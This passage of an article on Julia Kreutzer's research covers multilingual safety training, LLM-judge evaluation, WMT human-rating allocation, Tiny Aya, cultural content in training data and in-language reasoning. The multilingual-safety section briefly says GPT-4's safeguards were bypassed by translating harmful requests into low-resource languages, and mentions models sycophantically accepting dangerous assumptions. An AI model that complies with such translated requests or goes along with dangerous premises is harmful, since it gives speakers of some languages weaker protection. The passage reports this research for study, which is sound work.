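No speakers of the 23 languages chose the preferred answers or judged the results. Cohere's reward model did the first job and GPT-4 Turbo the second, so neither graded its own preferences, but the two models agreed on 87 percent of a sample of answers and may miss the same faults. The test prompts were also machine translations, which people had corrected in only five languages. The experiment shows that the training made GPT-4 Turbo more likely to favor the answers, but it didn't test whether speakers of languages such as Vietnamese or Turkish would agree.

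### Global and local harms

The first Aya model was trained on machine-translated examples of refusals so that it would refuse harmful requests. Experts found that it gave 78 to 89 percent fewer harmful answers to hostile prompts, but Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Translating Safety* that the general quality of its answers suffered. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to improve both safety and general quality in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. Kreutzer was the fifth of that paper's seven authors.

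They first paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 prompts that might provoke harmful answers. The writers marked about two thirds as global, meaning people anywhere would recognise the harm, and the rest as local. One local prompt, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The harm is clear only to someone who knows that the Badjao are an indigenous group that has had little access to schooling in the Philippines.

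The researchers took 100 prompts from each language, had Command R+ write variations, and collected answers from two models, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer of each pair. The researchers mixed these 5,457 safety examples with 30,000 ordinary ones and trained an early version of Aya 23 in six of the languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They trained one version only to imitate the preferred answers, and another on the same answers and then with DPO.

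Imitation cut harmful answers by 56.6 percent and the version with DPO cut them by 54.7 percent, as measured with GPT-4. Both also answered ordinary requests better, with win rates of 67.4 and 71 percent over the original model. Adding DPO therefore improved general quality but not safety. On the native speakers' own prompts, the reduction with DPO ranged from 79 percent in Arabic to 32 percent in French, where local harms increased.

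With DPO, training on local harms alone gave the best results, even on global harms. GPT-4 classified 8.0 percent of answers to the global prompts as harmful after this training, compared with 12.2 percent after training on global harms. Without DPO, the difference was much smaller (11.0 versus 12.7 percent), and Aakanksha and colleagues called for more research into the cause.

Native speakers checked GPT-4's judgments in this study by rating a sample of answers, and they found about twice as much harm. They considered 56.7 percent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 30.8 percent for GPT-4. For the DPO version, the figures were 30.5 and 14.4 percent. Aakanksha and colleagues took the raters' agreement with GPT-4, which ranged from 67 to 82 percent depending on the model, as support for using it. The agreement does support their ranking of the methods, which was the same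 for people and GPT-4, but GPT-4's harm rates are much too low. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so any harm it failed to recognise was missed in both training and scoring.

Both multilingual studies relied on pairwise preferences, the format that had done worse than five-point ratings in Kreutzer's 2018 experiment. Neither study tried ratings, so her result still stands for the conditions she tested, but those conditions were different. Her students chose between similar translations, whereas Dang and colleagues usually paired a translated answer with a direct one, and a model can label hundreds of thousands of pairs at little cost. Leave-one-out also needs a score for every answer, so training uses numbers even when the original judgments were comparisons.

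### The case for multilingual safety

Kreutzer was the last author of *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. It found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even languages with plenty of data received little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own. Papers on English often did not state which language they studied. The survey covered only the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so it offers less evidence about safety research at machine learning conferences or inside companies.

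Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues recommended that authors name the languages they study. They also proposed research on better safety tests for more languages, ways to generate training data, and the conditions under which safety training in one language carries over to another. In 2023, Yong and two other researchers had shown that people could get around GPT-4's safeguards by translating a harmful request into a low-resource language.

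Kreutzer and her co-authors had already addressed policymakers in *Translating Safety*. They advised developers to consider other languages throughout training, report which languages their models cover, and employ annotators who know the relevant cultures. They developed the argument in a longer policy paper in May 2025, examining why the language gap persists and how it makes AI less safe for some people than for others. They also asked governments to support multilingual datasets, transparency and research.

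Other researchers have confirmed that protection is uneven. *MPO* (2025) tested three open models in six languages and found that they favoured safe answers over unsafe ones less strongly in the languages with fewer resources. Researchers agree less on whether more multilingual training will solve the problem. *Translating Safety* holds that including more languages can bring gains everywhere. But in *The Language Barrier* (2024), safety training in high-resource languages made a model less harmful, while the same training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* does not settle this, because Üstün and colleagues class all six of its languages as higher-resourced.

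The cause of the failures is also uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that the fault may lie in the model, in the filters that companies put around it, or in both, and recommends testing them separately. Aakanksha and colleagues tested models without such filters, so the harm rates they report may not match what users of a finished product would see. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) notes that most tests check only whether a model refuses. Such tests miss cases where the model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption, and they can count poor command of a language as a safety failure.

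Some critics accept the survey's diagnosis but doubt that data and technical fixes are enough. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these may raise test scores without giving speakers a say in what the systems are for. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, likewise objects to equating more training data with including communities. The Aya project went further than most in involving speakers, who wrote its instruction data and its harmful prompts. The two preference studies, however, used models to judge which answers were better.

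## Current research: evaluation, culture in training data and reasoning in the user's language

As of late 2026, Kreutzer is a Senior Research Scientist at Cohere Labs and an Associate Industry Member of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Her Mila profile page lists her long-standing aim of making language research more accessible and a second aim, finding more rigorous ways to measure progress. For the second, she has returned to machine translation, whose researchers compare systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). WMT's 2026 general translation task used a method she helped develop, though she did not co-write the reports on the 2025 and 2026 tasks.

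### Five habits from machine translation

Developers often compare two multilingual language models by giving both the same prompts and having a language model judge which answer is better. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found that this practice was not rigorous enough. Most test sets had fewer than 500 prompts per language, and some developers did not state which languages they had tested. The paper recommends five practices that machine translation researchers had adopted after similar problems. Most of its experiments compare Aya Expanse 8B, a Cohere model, with competing models of about the same size, usually with GPT-4o as the judge. A model's "lead" is the percentage of prompts it wins minus the percentage it loses.

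One practice is to write test prompts in the target language rather than translate them from English. Kreutzer and her co-authors took 250 human-written prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish and had four systems translate them into another language and back. On the original prompts, Aya Expanse led Google's Gemma 2 9B by 18 points. The lead grew to 32 points when a larger Aya Expanse model translated the prompts, but changed by only 2 points with Google Translate. The researchers suspect that Aya Expanse handles the oddities of translation better because it was trained on so much translated text. If so, translated prompts may also have inflated the results of Cohere's models in the 2024 preference study in 23 languages.

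*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that translated tests are not yet fully reliable, but argues that ignoring them wastes a chance to track progress in more languages. It also finds that existing test sets, because of the languages they include, make models look better at low-resource languages than they are.

Translation researchers also check whether a difference could be due to chance. When two models are evenly matched and there are no ties, the 95 percent margin of error on the lead is about 11 points with 300 prompts and 5 points with 1,500. Ranking close translation systems usually takes about 1,500 prompts. Cohere had already reported, without significance tests, that Aya Expanse beat Qwen2.5 7B in 23 languages. When Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the comparison, Aya Expanse's average lead was 49 points, ranging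 from a 21-point loss in English to a 93-point win in Hebrew. A handful of prompts was enough to establish the win in Hebrew, but 300 were too few to tell which model was better in Chinese. Kreutzer and colleagues add that a significant difference may still be too small for users to notice.

The next two habits are to break down average scores and to examine where models differ. In one set of scores, Qwen2-7B ranked first and Mixtral-8x7B second on average, but Mixtral did better on a test of general knowledge and ranked below second in mathematics for languages with fewer resources. Qwen2.5 7B lost heavily to Aya Expanse overall, but sorting the prompts showed that it tended to win on long prompts and on mathematics and puzzles.

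The last habit is to publish the exact prompts, code and outputs. On German multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of three models with one wording of the instructions (50.4 percent) and last with another (48.2 percent). The percentages fit a test of about 140 questions, where the gap between them is three questions, so the example also shows that a small test is weak evidence for ranking models.

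Language models used as judges also need testing. The researchers compared four of them with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, in 18 languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o averaged 0.28, Cohere's Command A 0.26, GPT-4 Turbo 0.25 and Aya Expanse 32B 0.20, and the best judge varied by language. The 2024 preference study had used GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. The votes are also a weak standard because many are ties, whose share in the six most common languages rose from 29 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024. Ties were also a drawback of pairwise comparison in Kreutzer's doctoral work.

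### Open judges

Closed models used as judges can change without notice or disappear. Several popular tests relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since begun retiring. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) introduces free software that runs four such tests with any judge and records every setting. Kreutzer is the sixth of seven authors.

The default judge gives each answer a score s from 0 to 10, and the software turns the difference into a probability, much as the Bradley–Terry model did in Kreutzer's 2018 study:

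P(B better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 · (s_B − s_A)))

Scores of 8 for B and 5 for A give 71 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. A narrow win therefore counts for less than a clear one, whereas a verdict that only names the winner treats both the same.

In English, the best judges agreed with human votes at a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them, the open model Gemma 4 31B, cost 25 cents per thousand judgments, less than any other judge tested. The researchers scored 0.2 when they labelled 200 comparisons themselves. They describe the judges as better than this, although no judge scored above 0.17 in English. The results better support the conclusion that an open judge does about as well as a closed one on a task where people disagree a lot. The software supports 33 languages and leaves out three in which the judges might have been guessing.

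JudgeArena can also estimate a model's Elo rating, the score that Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) computes from users' votes. For 20 models, the estimates were off by 54 points on average. A model rated 54 points above another wins about 58 percent of the time, so the method can place a new model roughly but cannot rank models with similar ratings.

### Spending human ratings on the best models

Human ratings remain the standard at WMT, where about 15 to 20 systems compete for each language pair. Normally people rate every system on the same texts, so much of the budget goes to systems that clearly cannot win. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of what to rate next as a bandit problem. Each system is an arm, and pulling it means asking people to rate its next translation. The goal is only to identify the best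 arms, whereas the goal of the bandit methods in Kreutzer's earlier work was to collect high rewards.

In the simplest version, people first rate five translations from every system. The program then ranks the systems by average score and picks the next one to rate at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank. With 15 systems, the current leader gets about 30 percent of these ratings, the runner-up 15 percent and the last system 2 percent, whereas an equal split would give each 6.7 percent. The ranking changes as ratings come in, and because every system can still be picked, it approaches the true ranking as more ratings are collected.

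Zouhar and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal under certain assumptions, including that the scores of all systems vary equally, which is not true of real scores. The proof also depends on their measure of ranking errors, which weights each system by 1/rank², so confusing the top two counts about 2,000 times as much as confusing the ninth and tenth. If every rank mattered equally, treating all systems equally would be best.

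A second version estimates how likely each pair of systems is to be in the wrong order and requests the rating that would reduce this uncertainty most. It stops requesting ratings for a leading system that is already far ahead, and it can include systems added later.

The researchers simulated both on 290,000 existing ratings from 37 WMT competitions. Averaged across different budgets, equal treatment scored 0.924, the 1/rank rule 0.951 and the second version 0.950, on a scale where 1 is the correct ranking. A program that could see the true ranking while choosing also scored 0.951, so there was little room for improvement.

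Starting with the hardest texts saves more effort but biases the results, because systems with few ratings have been tested only on hard texts. The researchers corrected for this by estimating each system's quality and each text's difficulty, and filling in the missing scores. With this correction and texts chosen for difficulty relative to rating time, the 1/rank rule reached 0.962 and equal treatment reached 0.942.

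As the program concentrates on the best systems, raters see fewer bad translations and may become stricter, a risk that is hard to simulate. WMT used dynamic sampling with live raters in 2026.

### Tiny Aya and an outside test of its balance

Kreutzer also co-wrote *Tiny Aya* (2026), which presents a successor to the earlier Aya models. The new model has 3.35 billion parameters and was trained on 70 languages. It comes as a base model, a version tuned for all its languages and three versions for particular regions. According to the abstract reproduced by Mila, it offers leading translation quality and "balanced performance across languages".

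In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, published in October 2026, Chen and Jumelet judged Tiny Aya "heavily skewed towards high resource languages". They tested models on 121,305 sentence pairs across 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ only in one word's ending, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table gives the base models' accuracy, with languages grouped by how much text each has in Common Crawl.

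| Model | Least text (36 languages) | Middle (20) | High (38) | Most text (7) | Gap between most and least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 68.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 30.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B | 66.3% | 86.4% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 31.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 66.7% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 65.0% | 82.9% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 32.2 |
| Qwen 3, 30B | 63.3% | 81.1% | 93.2% | 97.0% | 33.8 |
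| Tiny Aya, 3.35B | 62.1% | 74.1% | 88.0% | 97.6% | 35.5 |

Every model scores lower in languages with fewer resources, and Tiny Aya's decline is only slightly steeper than the others'. But Tiny Aya keeps up with much larger models in the seven languages with the most resources and falls 7 to 14 points behind them in the middle group. One would expect the opposite from a model built for balance across languages.

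The claim, however, concerns translation, understanding and writing in the languages Tiny Aya supports, while Chen and Jumelet tested one grammatical skill. Tiny Aya was also not trained on many of the languages they used, such as Gothic and Hittite. Unsupported languages may also explain why Tiny Aya's scores vary so much within the second-richest group, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points compared with 2 to 5 for the others. Results for the supported languages alone would be a fairer test of the claim.

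Chen and Jumelet also found that tuning a model to follow instructions usually weakens its grammar, but that Tiny Aya lost the least. Averaged over languages, its above-chance accuracy fell by 1.4 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for Gemma 4. When asked directly which sentence was correct, however, the tuned Tiny Aya was right only 55 percent of the time.

JudgeArena tested how well Tiny Aya answers difficult prompts. Tiny Aya ranked fifth of eight open models, ahead of two European models more than twice its size, Apertus-8B and EuroLLM-9B. It won 12 percent of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in Chinese and 3 to 5 percent in Arabic, Polish and Ukrainian.

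### How much culture the training data contains

A model can write a language correctly and still know little about the people who speak it. Many researchers try to fix this with better prompts or extra tuning, assuming the model has already learned what it needs. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examines the training data instead. Kreutzer and Marzieh Fadaee were the senior advisers.

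Cohere's Command A model labelled 5.6 million examples from ten datasets by topic, task, place and kind of cultural content. The kinds of cultural content were knowledge (the meaning of a Nepali festival), social behaviour (how to approach strangers in the United States), preferences (an opinion on Brexit), bias, and general references to things such as food and holidays. The table shows the main dataset for each stage of training.

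| Stage | Dataset | Cultural content | Share of examples on mathematics | Cultural content within arts and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% | 42% | 49% |
| Preferences | UltraFeedback | 17.9% | 4% | 36% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 89% | 26% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline, but the share of cultural examples is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. The preference set contains fewer cultural examples because it is much smaller. Its share is probably higher because it has far less mathematics. With only one dataset per stage, the figures may reflect the habits of particular dataset builders as much as the stages.

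The drop after pretraining is probably too large to be an artefact, but the method exaggerates it. The researchers gave Command A whole documents from the pretraining set but only the prompts from the others, and a long document has more room for a cultural reference. They also sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so the 65 percent figure comes from a far more multilingual mixture than the full collection. CulturaX combines mC4 and OSCAR, two of the collections that Kreutzer's 2021 audit examined for basic quality.

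The labels are uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among three annotators ranged from 0.24 (French) to 0.57 (Korean) on the kind of culture, but from 0.47 to 0.94 on the place. Command A's agreement with the majority on culture ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. Noise of this size could make the difference between 12 and 18 percent unreliable, but probably not the difference between 65 and 1 percent.

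Adding languages brought in more places but raised the share of cultural content only temporarily. Who wrote the data mattered more. Volunteers wrote the Aya dataset in their own languages, and 68 percent of it had cultural content. Even within a language, some places dominate. In CulturaX, 74 percent of the cultural examples in Portuguese with a known location concern Brazil, and 32 percent of those in Spanish concern Spain.

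The researchers then tried two remedies on Tiny Aya. Further training on only the 475,000 cultural examples of an instruction dataset raised accuracy on a test of social norms by just 0.2 points and lowered the mathematics score by 5. The better remedy kept all 3.1 million examples and attached the labels to them as extra text. Compared with the same training without labels, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 73.4 percent on social norms and from 41.3 to 47.3 percent on a test of bias, while the cultural knowledge score fell by one point. Labels can help a model use what is in the data but cannot supply missing facts. The labels also covered topic, task and place, so the gain may not come from the culture labels alone.

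### Reasoning in the user's language

Before they answer, reasoning models write out intermediate steps, usually in English even when the question is in another language. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) want models to reason in the user's language. Kreutzer and Fadaee were again the senior advisers.

They mainly argue that people should be able to check a model's reasoning, especially in fields such as medicine, and that only people who read English can do this when the model reasons in English. They add that a question can lose some of its meaning when a model translates it for itself, and that the model may recall some cultural knowledge more easily in the local language.

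*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), led by Zheng-Xin Yong, the first author of the multilingual safety survey, examined what a trained model can do when answering. According to Mofakhami and colleagues, such models switch between quoting the question in its own language and reasoning in English. An instruction can to some extent move the reasoning into another well-resourced language, but accuracy falls. The 2026 paper disputes that this loss is unavoidable and changes the training instead.

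The researchers trained Tiny Aya on a mixture of three kinds of data:

- About two million English examples with written-out reasoning teach it to solve problems.
- Translations of such examples into 44 languages, mostly fewer than 5,000 per language, teach it to reason in the language of the question.
- 4.9 million ordinary questions and answers in 67 languages, with the reasoning left empty, preserve its command of languages for which it sees no reasoning.

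The result is Tiny Aya L2-Thinker. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same material, but with all the reasoning in English. The table shows averages across the languages other than English. The writing score is a rating by a judge model, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Test | Accuracy, English reasoning | Accuracy, in-language reasoning | Reasoning in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|
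| Advanced mathematics | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9% |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2% |
| Following instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3% |
| Cultural questions | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8% |

On a sixth test, of school mathematics, the rate was 96.5 percent and accuracy fell by no more than 3 points. The tests cover 60 languages, including some in which the model had not been trained on any reasoning. In a smaller experiment, training on ten languages together carried over to new languages better than training on one or two, without lowering accuracy.

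Reasoning in the user's language lowers performance only slightly, except in advanced mathematics, where the model misses two fifths of the questions its counterpart answers correctly. It also scored nearly three points lower on the cultural questions, where it would have been expected to help if local knowledge were easier to access in the local language.

Instructing a model to reason in the user's language was a poor substitute for training it to do so. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size, to reason in the language of the prompt, it did so in at most a third of cases on any test. Writing the first words of its reasoning raised the rate to between 82 and 95 percent but lowered accuracy on four of the six tests, by about 12 points in advanced mathematics. Qwen3.5-4B still scored 27.6 there, more than twice L2-Thinker's score. In the languages with the least web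 text, however, L2-Thinker was more than 25 points ahead on average.

The in-language rate comes from a program that identifies the main language of the reasoning. It does not measure whether speakers find the text natural or whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Mofakhami and colleagues say that in-language reasoning would make the second question easier to study.
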